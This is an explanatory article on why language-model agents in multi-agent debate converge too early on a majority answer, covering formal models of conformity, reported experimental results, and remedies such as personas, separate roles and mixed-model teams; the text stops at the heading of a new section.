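# Keeping debating language models from agreeing too early: personas, separate roles and mixed models

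## How multi-agent debate works and what counts as agreeing too early

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Each agent consists of a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produces text by continuing the text it has received), its instructions, called the prompt, and its sampling settings. Often all the agents run on the same model. Their answers can still differ because the model picks each next piece of text at random from the likely continuations. One sampling setting, called temperature, controls how often it picks less likely continuations.

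In multi-agent debate, agents are meant to catch each other's mistakes. But they often agree quickly on whatever most of them wrote first. This is hard to distinguish from successful persuasion, because both end in agreement.

### The standard procedure

Much of the later work builds on a procedure that Du, Li and colleagues (2024) first described in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They compare it to how a student might solve an exam problem by two methods and, when the results differ, go back over both to find out why. The procedure runs as follows.

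1. Every agent receives the question with the same starting prompt and answers it without seeing any other reply.
2. The program that runs the debate pastes the other agents' full replies, reasoning included, into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. Each agent writes a new reply. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for as many rounds as the experimenter has chosen.
4. If the agents still disagree after the last round, the majority answer counts as the group's answer.

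A round is one pass in which every agent writes one reply. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds, which makes six replies, with the independent first answers as round one. (Some later papers call the first answers round zero, so a "three-round" debate can mean three sets of replies in one paper and four in another.)

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, put the same thing in symbols. Agent $i$ gives a first answer $y_{i,1}$ to the question $x$. In every later round $t$ it gives

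$$y_{i,t} = \mathcal{D}(x, \{y_{1,t-1}, \dots, y_{N,t-1}\}),$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, and the debate's output is the most frequent of the answers in the final round. The operator $\mathcal{D}$ looks like a rule for weighing evidence, but it is only a prompt: it stands for whatever the model writes after reading the question and the previous answers. (Formal models of convergence put an explicit updating rule in its place.) Nothing in the procedure gives a right answer more weight than a wrong one. Du and colleagues call their step-two instruction a "consensus prompt", and they wrote it in two versions. One asks for an update based on the other agents' opinions, while the other presents those opinions as additional advice, which leaves more weight on the agent's own earlier answer and so makes for a longer debate.

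In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no accepted definition of debate. Only some researchers require the agents to reach a common answer, and some have opponents argue before a judge, who decides. The survey counts an exchange as a debate if two or more agents discuss the same task and can oppose each other over multiple rounds. This excludes a single agent reflecting on its own work, one-way feedback, and pipelines in which each agent does a different subtask and hands over the result. In the survey's most common design, which is close to the one above, all agents read each other's replies word for word and a vote decides the outcome.

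### One question, two outcomes

Suppose, as an invented example, that a shop raises the price of a 200-euro coat by 20 percent and a month later takes 20 percent off the new price. What does the coat cost now? The answer is 192 euros, because the rise brings the price to 240 and 20 percent of 240 is 48. The tempting wrong answer is 200, which assumes that the two changes cancel out.

Three agents answer. A and B both write 200 and say that a rise and a cut of the same percentage cancel out. C writes 192 and shows the two steps. In the second round, the agents can move toward either answer.

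Suppose C, the only agent with the right answer, persuades the others. A reads C's working, checks that 20 percent of 240 is 48, not 40, and changes its answer to 192. B does the same. C finds no calculation in the other two replies and keeps its answer.

Now suppose C joins the wrong majority. A and B each read one reply that matches their own and one that doesn't, and they stay at 200. C reads two replies that give 200, writes that on reflection the changes do cancel, and changes its answer to 200.

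| Agent | Round one | Round two, if C persuades A and B | Round two, if A and B absorb C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 192 | 200 |
| B | 200 | 192 | 200 |
| C | 192 | 192 | 200 |

Both debates end in unanimous agreement, and in both, a vote on the first answers would have produced 200, which is wrong. When C persuaded A and B, the debate corrected the group's answer. When C adopted A and B's answer instead, the group's answer remained 200 and the only sign of doubt disappeared.

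### Correction, conformity and second thoughts

You can't tell from the final answers alone why an agent switched to the common one. A changed to 192 because C's calculation had exposed a mistake, which is correction. C changed to 200 because A and B had both written it, though neither had given a reason that holds up when checked. This is conformity, a change of answer caused by what the other agents said rather than by the merit of their reasons.

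A might also have worked through the sum and reached 192 on its own if it had been asked again without seeing the other replies. In that case, C's reply made no difference to A's answer, although the transcript would look the same as if C had persuaded A.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separate these cases by giving each agent its second turn in three parallel versions, all starting from the same first answer. In one version the agent reconsiders with no other replies in view. In another it sees the other agents' answers without their reasoning, and in another it sees answers and reasoning together. Apply this to C, whose first answer was 192:

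- If C moves to 200 when it reconsiders alone, the change doesn't need A and B to explain it. Hao and colleagues call this reconsideration instability.
- If C holds at 192 alone but moves to 200 on seeing the bare answers, no argument can have moved it, because it saw none. They call this strict conformity.
- If C holds in both of those versions and gives way only on reading the reasoning, then the reasoning made the difference, though not necessarily its soundness. A fluent bad argument would land here too.

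Running the test once on one agent provides little evidence, because random sampling alone can change an answer. The method therefore relies on counting results across many questions.

An agent that changes its answer to match the majority can end up right or wrong. If A and B had been right and C wrong, C could have corrected its answer by following them. Hao and colleagues therefore also sort the changes by outcome: from wrong to right, from right to wrong, or from one wrong answer to another. Conformity is still a poor way to choose an answer, because the agent adopts the majority's answer whether or not it is right.

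Agreement in a debate should be measured from the agents' answers, because their statements of agreement are a weak guide to it. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) has each agent label how far it agrees with the reply it is answering, and separately records whether the agent's own answer changes. An agent can write that it strongly agrees without changing its answer.

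### When agreement comes too early

Premature convergence is agreement reached before the agents have used the evidence and alternatives available to them, so that an early error becomes the group's answer. In the coat debate, the agents agreed on 200 before anyone had checked C's calculation. Agreement can be fast without being premature. If all three agents had multiplied correctly at the start, agreeing in round one would have been fine.

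*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a catalogue of how groups of agents fail, lists four forms of agreeing too early. Agents may treat the fact that others agree as evidence. An early answer or one dominant advocate may set the course of the debate so firmly that later rounds never change it. Agents may stop although information is missing or nobody has verified the work. Or the group may seem to converge while a real disagreement remains unresolved. The coat debate that ended at 200 fits more than one of these, because C took the others' agreement as evidence and the group never resolved the conflict between "they cancel" and "a fifth of 240 is 48".

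Experimenters can't directly observe whether a group has used its evidence, so they look for agents that disagree at first and end up unanimous on a wrong answer. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) calls this wrong-consensus convergence. Because it can happen, the natural rule of ending the debate as soon as everyone agrees is unsafe. That rule accepts a unanimous 200 as readily as a unanimous 192. Looking for wrong consensus misses groups that agreed too early but happened to be right, and it includes groups that weighed all their evidence and were still wrong.

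### Why the fair comparison is a vote

*Debate or Vote* (2025) splits multi-agent debate into two components, pooling several answers and having the agents communicate. Pooling can raise accuracy without any communication, so a debate among three agents can score higher than a single agent even if the debating didn't help.

The simplest way to pool independent answers is a majority vote, which takes the most frequent answer without any discussion. The winning answer doesn't need more than half the votes. "Independent" means only that the agents have not communicated, so their errors may still coincide. When all the answers come from one model, researchers call the method self-consistency, after *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced it. The idea is that correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistaken ones are more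 likely to reach different answers. A vote fails on the coat question because the mistaken lines of reasoning reach the same answer.

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of two-option question correctly 70 percent of the time, and its errors are statistically independent. A majority vote over nine answers would then be right about 90 percent of the time. A debate that used nine replies and scored 85 percent would look successful because it beat the single agent by 15 points, but nine agents voting without debating would have done better.

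In a matched-budget comparison, debate and the control generate the same number of answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compares three agents debating for three rounds with a vote over nine answers. Du and colleagues compare three agents debating for two rounds with a vote over six. This matches the number of answers but not the number of tokens, the word fragments in which models take in and produce text. From the second round on, each debating agent has to read the others' replies, and reading uses tokens too. A debate that ties with a vote at a matched budget has therefore usually used more tokens.

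The vote over equally many answers tests whether debate is worth the extra computation. It doesn't isolate the influence of the other agents, because only debating agents get to reconsider their answers. To isolate that influence, *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) adds a control in which the same agents revise for the same number of rounds but see only their own earlier replies. It also takes a vote over the first answers alone, which shows whether the exchange improved the group's answer.

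### Three levels at which agents can differ

If agents agree too early because they are too similar, the obvious fix is to make them different. They can differ in how they are configured, what they write, and which questions they get wrong, but a difference in one does not guarantee a difference in the next.

Configuration covers the underlying model, the prompt and the sampling settings. If A is prompted to answer as an accountant, B as a shopkeeper and C as a mathematics teacher, the three differ in configuration. The accountant may write about margins and the shopkeeper about the sales season, yet both may conclude that the coat costs 200 euros. Zhu and colleagues define answer diversity as the number of distinct answers in the group, so differences in wording or reasoning don't count. Answer diversity in the opening round of the coat debate is two.

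Even distinct answers may not help. If agents A, B and C answer 200, 208 and 196, answer diversity is at its maximum for three agents, but all three are wrong. A group needs members that fail on different questions. Suppose three agents take a ten-question test and each gets three wrong. If they all miss the same three questions, a majority vote scores seven. If no two miss the same question, at least two agents are right on every question and the vote scores ten, even though each agent still scores only seven.

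Researchers speak of correlated errors when agents tend to be wrong on the same questions, and often in the same way. Batra and colleagues turn the correlation into a count of effective voters. For three agents,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how far the agents are right and wrong together. With $\rho = 0$ the three count as three voters, and with $\rho = 1$ they count as one. Debate can itself push $\rho$ up. Once C has copied A's answer, C's agreement adds no evidence to A's, so three matching answers after an exchange may be worth less than three matching answers before it.

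A designer can set the configuration directly and can only hope to change the errors. Yet the errors are where a remedy has to arrive, because when every agent fails on the same question, neither a vote nor an exchange has a right answer to pick up. (There are exceptions: Du and colleagues print debates in which every agent starts out wrong and the group ends up right. The agents then have to discover the answer along the way, and no one can plan on that.)

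Designers mainly use three methods to keep agents from agreeing too early. They can give each agent a persona, which is an identity, expertise, viewpoint or thinking style written into its prompt. They can give the agents separate roles, for example by having one propose an answer and another oppose it. Or they can build a mixed-model team, in which the agents run on different underlying models. Personas and roles change a model's instructions but not the blind spots it has from training. The models in a mixed team have been trained differently, though models trained on similar text may still share many mistakes.

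## Why copies of one model settle on the first majority

Two main formal accounts describe what happens when copies of one model debate. In the first, each agent treats the replies it reads as evidence about the idea behind them, while in the second it counts them as votes. Both imply that debate among copies adds little beyond a vote on the opening answers. They differ on how strongly the agents conform, and the experiments fit the first account better on that point.

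### Replies as clues to an idea

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), start from a latent concept, the idea a writer has in mind before choosing any words. Two obvious candidates for the coat question are "equal percentages cancel", which leads to 200 euros, and "take the second percentage from the new price", which leads to 192. An agent can't observe which concept the question calls for, so it infers one from the question and the replies it can see, then writes an answer to match.

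The main assumption is that the concept carries all the information. Once an agent has a concept in mind, neither the wording of the question nor the other replies make any further difference to what it writes. Let $\theta$ stand for a concept, $x$ for the question, $z_j^{(t)}$ for agent $j$'s reply in round $t$, and $\phi_i$ for whatever makes agent $i$ the model it is, such as its architecture and training data. Then, by their Lemma 4.2,

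$$P(z_i^{(t+1)} \mid Z^{(t)}, x, \phi_i) \propto \sum_{\theta} \underbrace{P(z_i^{(t+1)} \mid \theta, \phi_i)\, P(x \mid \theta, \phi_i)\, P(\theta \mid \phi_i)}_{\text{the agent on its own}} \; \underbrace{\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j^{(t)} \mid \theta, \phi_i)}_{\text{skew from the replies}}$$

where $Z^{(t)}$ is the set of all $n$ replies from the previous round. The first group of terms is what the agent would use if it answered alone. The product is the effect of the debate. It gives more weight to concepts that explain the replies well, and because it is a product, every further reply multiplies the effect of the ones before it.

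An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect is. Suppose an agent, before reading any replies, gives 60 percent probability to the right method for the coat and 40 percent to the idea that the changes cancel. It considers a reply of 200 four times as likely from someone who thinks the changes cancel as from someone who uses the right method, and the reverse for a reply of 192. It then reads two replies of 200 and one of 192. The 192 offsets one of the 200s, and the other 200 multiplies the odds of cancelling by four, from 40:60 to 160:60. The agent now gives 73 percent to the wrong method. With five replies of 200 and one of 192, it would give the wrong method more than 99 percent.

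The calculation counts every reply as independent evidence, even when copies of one model make the same mistake or one agent has copied another's answer. The formula does not discount these repeated answers, although a careful reader would.

Estornell and Liu derive three results from this. The first, Theorem 5.1, concerns $n$ agents with identical configurations. As $n$ grows, the probability that a round of debate changes the concept the agents find most likely goes to zero. All the agents read the same pool of replies in the same way, so with enough replies they all infer the same concept. (The printed proof stops at agreement within a round. To carry it into the next round, one needs the further step that replies written with a concept in mind are best explained by that concept. This is reasonable when writer and reader are the same model, and less obviously so when they aren't.)

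Theorem 5.2 is the closest result to a formal statement that the majority wins. Suppose at least $m$ of the replies point most strongly to one concept $\theta'$. As $m$ grows, the agent's next reply comes to depend only on $\theta'$, and not on the dissenting replies or the question. The theorem doesn't require the agents to be copies, so a different model that reads the same sentence often enough is affected in the same way.

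Both theorems apply whether the majority is right or wrong. To distinguish the two cases, Estornell and Liu define a misconception. A model has a misconception about a true concept if, for more than half of the questions that come from that concept, the model treats a particular wrong concept as a better explanation of the question than the true one. By Theorem 5.4, the more agents share a misconception, the lower the agents' average accuracy in the final round. In their example, a question about the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads", the models connect the song with West Virginia but then treat West Virginia and Virginia as the same place, and all answer incorrectly. Estornell and Liu doubt that adding more models would fix this, since models trained on overlapping text have probably learned the same confusion.

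The first two theorems describe what happens as the number of agents or repeated replies grows without limit, but most debates have three to six agents, so how strongly a majority influences a model in a small group has to be measured. Estornell and Liu gave models eleven replies to a question, $m$ of them arguing for a chosen target answer and the rest for something else, and recorded how often a model then gave the target answer. The rate rose with $m$, though less after diversity pruning, in which the model sees only a varied subset of the replies. They plot these results as curves but give no percentages. Their descriptions of the set-up also differ slightly, with targets chosen at random in the main text and fixed in the appendix.

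The appendix version is easier to interpret for arithmetic than for yes-no questions. On arithmetic questions the target was the correct answer minus 30, so any model that echoed it was making a mistake. On yes-no questions the target was always "yes", which is often true, so a model may have answered "yes" for that reason. Another result in the same paper doesn't fit well with the idea of a static debate. A single copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, scored 53 percent on arithmetic, while six copies scored 88 percent after ten rounds. The comparison doesn't include a majority vote, though, so pooling alone might account for much of the rise.

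### Replies as votes to count

*Debate or Vote* takes a simpler view of what an agent does with the other replies. Each agent starts with a score for every possible answer, as though it had already seen a few votes. An agent with scores of 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one gives the right answer with probability 2/3. When it reads the replies of the last round, its own included, it adds one point to an answer for every agent that gave it. (Formally, the scores are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of expressing uncertainty about a set of probabilities. The agent first draws a set of probabilities from this distribution and then draws its answer from them. Adding counts to the parameters is the correct Bayesian update for this distribution.)

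Under these rules, a round of debate leaves an agent's expected belief in the right answer exactly where it was. The derivation takes three steps. Let $S$ be the total of an agent's scores and $p$ the share that belongs to the right answer. The agent reads $n$ replies, of which $c$ are right. Its new belief is

$$p' = \frac{Sp + c}{S + n}.$$

Suppose the average belief among the agents it reads equals its own. Copies of one model that all start alike and all read each other meet this condition. The expected number of right replies is then $np$, and so

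$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p.$$

In such a debate, an agent's confidence in the right answer is what mathematicians call a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its current value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. The agent may become more or less sure of the right answer, but the possible increases and decreases, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out.

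If three agents each start with a score of 2 for the right option and 1 for the wrong one, each is right with probability 0.667, and a majority vote on their opening answers is right with probability 0.741. The outcome of one round of debate then depends on how many of those opening answers happened to be right.

| Right opening answers | Probability | Each agent's new belief in the right answer | Probability that the next vote is right |
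|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.333 | 0.259 |
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.741 |
| 3 | 0.296 | 0.833 | 0.926 |

The average belief, weighting the rows by their probabilities, is 0.667, as it must be. But the vote is now right with probability 0.724, down from 0.741, because the agents have read the same replies and moved in the same direction, so their errors have begun to coincide. The correlation between any two agents is 1/12, which makes the three agents equivalent to about 2.6 independent voters by the effective-voter formula that Batra and colleagues use. A second round lowers the vote's probability of being right to 0.718. If the group had used its six answers for an independent vote instead, with a coin toss for ties, it would have been right with probability 0.790.

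The example assumes that each agent favours the right answer. If the scores are 1 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, the results are reversed, so the opening vote is right with probability 0.259 and a round of debate raises this to 0.276. Correlation between the agents' answers makes the vote less likely to pick the answer they favour, whether that answer is right or wrong. On a question like the coat, where most copies make the same mistake, debate therefore helps slightly, but the vote is still likely to be wrong.

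### Does belief really stay flat?

A vote should therefore do about as well as a debate, and in the experiments in *Debate or Vote* it did better, even though the debates used several times as many answers. On seven benchmarks, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, averaged 76.9 percent when they voted. The best of the nine debate designs averaged 73.8 percent, and a single agent averaged 72.1 percent. With Llama-3.1-8B, a similar-sized model from Meta, the figures were 72.4, 69.9 and 62.0 percent.

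The paper also tracks the five agents' average accuracy from round to round, as a stand-in for their belief in the right answer, and describes the curves as essentially flat. Several are, including Qwen's on medical questions, where accuracy was 80.2 percent in both the first and fifth rounds. But Qwen's accuracy fell from 49.4 to 40.5 percent on formal logic and from 77.4 to 72.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, which looks more like a slow decline than accuracy that stays the same on average.

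The curves also begin at round one, so they may miss an earlier change in accuracy. A single Qwen agent gets 81.4 percent of the arithmetic questions right when it answers alone, while the five agents average 54.0 percent at round one. The paper counts the opening answers as round zero, which implies that round one is the first exchange. If so, the agents lost a lot of accuracy before the flat stretch started, whereas in a martingale the expected accuracy would have stayed the same. Part of the drop could be an artefact, for instance of long replies running into the 512-token limit.

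A more direct check gives better evidence. The experimenters stopped formal logic debates at three points, ran the next round five times from each, and compared average accuracy before and after. Across two models, the largest change was 2.3 percentage points, and the others were about one percentage point or less.

The counting model fails more clearly at predicting agreement. Real agents often become unanimous within a round or two, but in the worked example the chance that all three agents give the same answer rises only from 33 percent at the start to 39 percent after one round. It stays below 47 percent however long the agents debate, because each reply adds one point to a growing total and so matters less and less.

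Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sets of four peer answers, using the answer key to control how many were right. GPT-4o then answered correctly 14.0 percent of the time when one of the four was right, 61.2 percent when two were, and 89.2 percent when three were. If an agent weighed votes in proportion, its accuracy would rise less steeply than 25, 50 and 75 percent, because its own prior opinion would hold it back. GPT-4o instead exaggerated the majority, which is much closer to Estornell and Liu's formula, in which replies multiply, than to a model in which they add up.

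### How much of the switching is conformity?

Agents' steep response to constructed majorities doesn't show how much of the change in their answers during an ordinary debate comes from the other agents. To measure this, Hao and colleagues compared three parallel second turns, in which agents reconsidered alone, saw the other agents' bare answers, or saw those answers with reasoning. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions. The analysis covers the 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed and for which second-turn records exist, or 5,200 agent-question pairs.

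| What the agent did | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 (37.0%) | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Held alone, then adopted a bare peer answer | 960 (18.5%) | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Held in both, then adopted a peer answer with its reasoning | 487 (9.4%) | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Never changed | 1,687 (32.4%) | | | |
| Other patterns | 143 (2.8%) | | | |

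Reconsideration alone accounts for the largest group of changes. Of the 2,436 agents that switched after seeing other agents' answers without arguments, 55 percent also switched when they reconsidered without seeing anyone else's answer, though not always to the same one. Counting every switch in a debate as conformity would therefore greatly overstate it. Still, among the 3,277 pairs that kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 29.3 percent gave way to a peer's answer, which is a large share given that it came with no argument.

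These shares come from one model given one instruction, and they vary with both. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent. On another benchmark, GPT-4o changed 8.8 percent of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7 percent when told to reconsider.

The accuracy figures also test the fair-game result, and individual belief does not stay flat in them. On the disputed questions, the agents' average accuracy was 36.9 percent at first, 42.2 percent after reconsidering alone and 45.9 percent after reading the full replies. But reading the replies did not make the group's vote more accurate than reconsidering alone did. Over all 4,900 questions, the vote was right 76.2 percent of the time at the start and 77.35 percent after either treatment. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the full replies changed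 107 group answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong, and used 57 percent more tokens.

If agents simply move to the majority answer, individual accuracy should rise without any gain for the group. In the worked example, if each of the three agents adopts the majority answer, its probability of being right rises from 0.667 to 0.741, but the majority vote was already right with probability 0.741. A rise in individual accuracy during a debate is therefore weak evidence that the debate worked.

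### What the arguments could add

Neither account includes the quality of the arguments. The counting model uses only the final answer in each reply, so C's calculation for the coat carries no more weight than A's unsupported 200. In Estornell and Liu's model, the text of a reply matters only as a sign of the concept behind it, and agents have no separate step for checking the reasoning for errors.

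Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add such a step to the counting model. After reading the replies, each agent also distributes a fixed number of points, $m$, according to its own critique of them. Let $b$ be the number of critique points the right answer can expect, and let $w$ be the weight of each peer's vote. If the peers' average belief again equals the agent's own, then

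$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = p + \frac{b - mp}{S + m + wn}.$$

Belief now drifts towards the truth if the critique gives the right answer a larger share than the agent's current belief does, and away from it if the share is smaller. If the earlier agent with scores of 2 and 1 reads three replies and gets one critique point that always goes to the right answer, its expected belief in that answer rises from 0.667 to 0.714. If the point is equally likely to go to either answer, expected belief falls to 0.643. The gain shrinks each round because the denominator keeps growing, while the agents become more correlated. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debates often improve for a round or so and then get worse.

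The theorem shows what good critique would achieve, but not whether models are capable of it. The evidence from ordinary models is mixed. Hao and colleagues compared agents that had equal numbers of peers agreeing with them. After seeing only their peers' answers, agents that started wrong switched to an available right answer 33.1 percent of the time, while agents that started right switched to a wrong one 24.4 percent of the time. Agents that only counted answers would show no such gap, so these agents were doing some checking. When they could also read their peers' reasoning, both rates rose by seven or eight points and the gap stayed about the same, so the reasoning made agents more likely to switch but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

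In a second experiment by the same group, one peer presented a wrong answer in four ways, on questions chosen because GPT-4o had already proved easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer in 64.4 percent of cases and a confident assertion of it in 64.8 percent. The rate rose to 78.2 percent when the answer came with generic text that looked like reasoning but solved nothing, and to 87.0 percent with a plausible wrong argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was harder to mislead. It adopted the confident assertion in 23.8 percent of cases but the answer with generic text in only 11.8 percent, which suggests that the model detected the lack of reasoning. The plausible wrong argument still raised its rate to 37.2 percent. These rates don't carry over to normal debates, because the questions were specially selected and the more elaborate messages were also longer, but they suggest that the ability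 to critique differs between models.

It can also be trained. Liu and colleagues gave a model pairs of its own solutions, often with conflicting answers, and rewarded it for ending on the right answer. Five copies of Qwen3-8B with ordinary training for mathematics averaged 54.2 percent on four mathematics benchmarks when they voted and 53.6 percent after a round of debate. With the added training, the vote reached 56.7 percent and the debate 61.6 percent. That 4.9-point gain over the vote fits the drift theorem, but the budgets were unequal, because the vote used only the five opening answers, half as many as the debate. The skill also hardly transferred to four benchmarks outside mathematics, where debate added an average of 0.2 points to the vote.

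In one variant of the experiments in *Debate or Vote*, the program used the answer key to freeze any agent as soon as it gave a right answer. This raised average accuracy after five rounds from 70.8 to 82.9 percent, well above the vote's accuracy. Nobody has the answer key in practice, but the result shows that agents reach right answers during these debates and then abandon them.

However good the critique, an agent can't adopt the right answer from its peers if none of them has it. In Hao and colleagues' data, some agents started with a wrong answer and kept it when reconsidering alone. Of these, 49.2 percent had no peer with the right answer, and only 11.3 percent faced a majority that had it.

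### Which assumption each remedy breaks

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the optimistic and pessimistic theories of debate describe different situations. They take the optimistic theory from Hu and colleagues (2025), who use the same latent-concept model as Estornell and Liu but assume that at least one opening reply clearly expresses the right concept. The group's expected accuracy is higher with such a reply than without it. The pessimistic theory, the martingale, holds when the agents are interchangeable. On this view, the designer has to get at least one agent to give the right answer, then make the agents differ in a way that favours that answer.

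The first condition has a limited effect. When Hao and colleagues replaced one of four wrong peer answers with a right one, leaving a wrong majority of three, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 5.6 to 14.0 percent.

Personas break the assumption that all agents start with the same beliefs. An agent prompted as an accountant may favour different concepts from one prompted as a mathematician, so their opening answers can differ. This difference alone doesn't move the group towards the truth. An extension of the counting model in *Debate or Vote* covers agents with different beliefs. The group's average belief still stays the same in expectation, as long as the agents all read each other and their scores have the same total. Suppose two agents have scores of 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, and a third has 1 and 2. On average, the first two become less sure of the right answer and the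 third becomes surer, so the expected mean belief in the right answer remains 0.556. Any benefit from personas would have to come from better or less correlated opening answers, or from critique.

Separate roles break a different assumption, that every agent reads all the others and updates by the same rule. Yoa and colleagues study a setup in which only a leader receives messages from the other agents, and they prove that the condition behind the martingale generally fails for that leader. Neutrality is then no longer guaranteed, but the drift could go either way. Breaking the condition may also matter little in practice. The restarted formal-logic debates gave near-flat results even though each agent read only some of the others, which can also violate the condition in theory. A role is more likely to help if it changes what the agent does with a reply, as when a critic must look for the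 faulty step. In Liu and colleagues' terms, this is an attempt to raise $b$.

Mixed models break the assumption that all agents share the same $\phi$, and they are the only one of these remedies that could also reduce the number of agents with a shared misconception. Different models may also hold their opinions with different firmness, which in the counting model means different score totals. The group's average belief can then drift towards the agents whose opinions change least. This helps if those agents tend to be right, and weighting answers by confidence is a deliberate attempt to get that benefit, but it hurts if they are merely overconfident. Theorem 5.2 still applies in either case, so once enough replies repeat one answer, a different model reading them comes under the same pressure as a copy would.

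## When differences among agents can help: independent errors and member quality

The case for making agents different rests on three claims: different agents make different mistakes; if their mistakes differ, at least one agent will usually have the right answer; and if one agent has the right answer, the group can recognise it.

Each claim can fail by itself. On the coat question, agents with different prompts can all answer 200, they can give different answers that are all wrong, or two wrong agents can outvote the one that is right.

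### What a vote gains from independent errors

The classic argument for pooling answers is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, that each is right more than half the time, and that their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right then approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Three agents at 70 percent already gain something, because the vote succeeds if all three or any two of them are right:

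$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

The table repeats the calculation for other teams of three. Its last column gives the chance that at least one member is right, which is the score a perfect judge would get by picking from the opening answers.

| Team | Best member | Majority vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 70%, always wrong together | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
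| Three at 70%, independent | 70.0% | 78.4% | 97.3% |
| Three at 40%, independent | 40.0% | 35.2% | 78.4% |
| One at 90%, two at 60%, independent | 90.0% | 79.2% | 98.4% |

If three independent agents are each right 70 percent of the time, exactly one of them is right on 18.9 percent of the questions, and the other two outvote it. A debate could in principle correct the group's answer on those questions. If each agent is right only 40 percent of the time, the theorem implies that adding voters makes the majority vote less accurate, even though at least one agent is right on most questions.

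These figures assume that agents who are wrong all give the same wrong answer, as they must when there are only two options. With more options, wrong votes can split. Suppose two of five agents are right on a ten-option question and the other three pick wrong options at random. Those three all pick different options 69 percent of the time, and the right answer then wins with two votes. The accuracy of the vote therefore depends on both how often agents fail on the same question and whether they give the same wrong answer.

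### A better agent or a different one

The last row of the table shows that diversity can lower accuracy. The vote is right if all three agents are right (32.4 percent), if the strong agent and exactly one weak agent are right (43.2 percent), or if only the two weak agents are right (3.6 percent). The total is 79.2 percent, almost eleven points below the strong agent's score alone. Replacing two copies of a 90-percent model with two independent 60-percent models therefore makes the team more diverse but much less accurate, even if the copies never disagreed.

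The two newcomers would each have to be right 75 percent of the time to break even. Below that, their agreement is too weak as evidence to outweigh the stronger agent's answer. When both 60-percent agents contradict the 90-percent agent, the odds are four to one that the 90-percent agent is right (0.9 × 0.4² against 0.1 × 0.6²). In a vote weighted by known accuracy, the two weaker agents would therefore never change the result. Equal votes make more sense when the members are close in quality, or when nobody knows which is best.

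### How correlation shrinks a team

Let each of $n$ agents be right with probability $p$, and let $r$ be the average correlation between two agents' being right. The share of agents that are right varies from question to question, with variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)r\bigr].$$

For independent agents the bracket equals 1. The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents whose vote share would vary by the same amount, which gives

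$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

This is the general form of the three-agent formula that Batra and colleagues use. At a correlation of 0.5, sixteen agents count as 16/8.5, or about 1.9, independent agents. Doubling the team to 32 barely raises this figure, which can never exceed $1/r$, here 2. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studies repeated attempts at competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6 independent attempts.

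The formula also shows what can go wrong when a mixed team has more models from one family of related models than from others. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a paper on models that read both images and text, applies the formula to each family separately. Five models from one family with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.1 effective votes but cast five, enough to outvote four unrelated models. The paper proposes that each family vote internally and then cast a single vote. If all the families are the same size, this has no advantage over an ordinary vote.

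An effective number describes how much the vote share varies, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a condition for when the majority is wrong. Suppose a shared factor makes a question easier or harder for all the agents, and their errors are otherwise independent. The majority vote of a very large group is then wrong on exactly those questions where each agent's chance of being right is below one half.

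Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, each agent has an 85 percent chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 55 percent chance on the other half. In the second, each agent has a 75 percent chance on nine questions in ten and a 25 percent chance on the tenth, which contains a trap. Both cases have an average accuracy of 70 percent and a correlation of 0.107, so the effective number never exceeds 9.3 in either. But with enough agents, a majority vote gets every question right in the first case and only 90 percent right in the second. Adding voters can make up for noise that the agents share, but if most of them share a misconception, it makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

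### How alike are the errors of different models?

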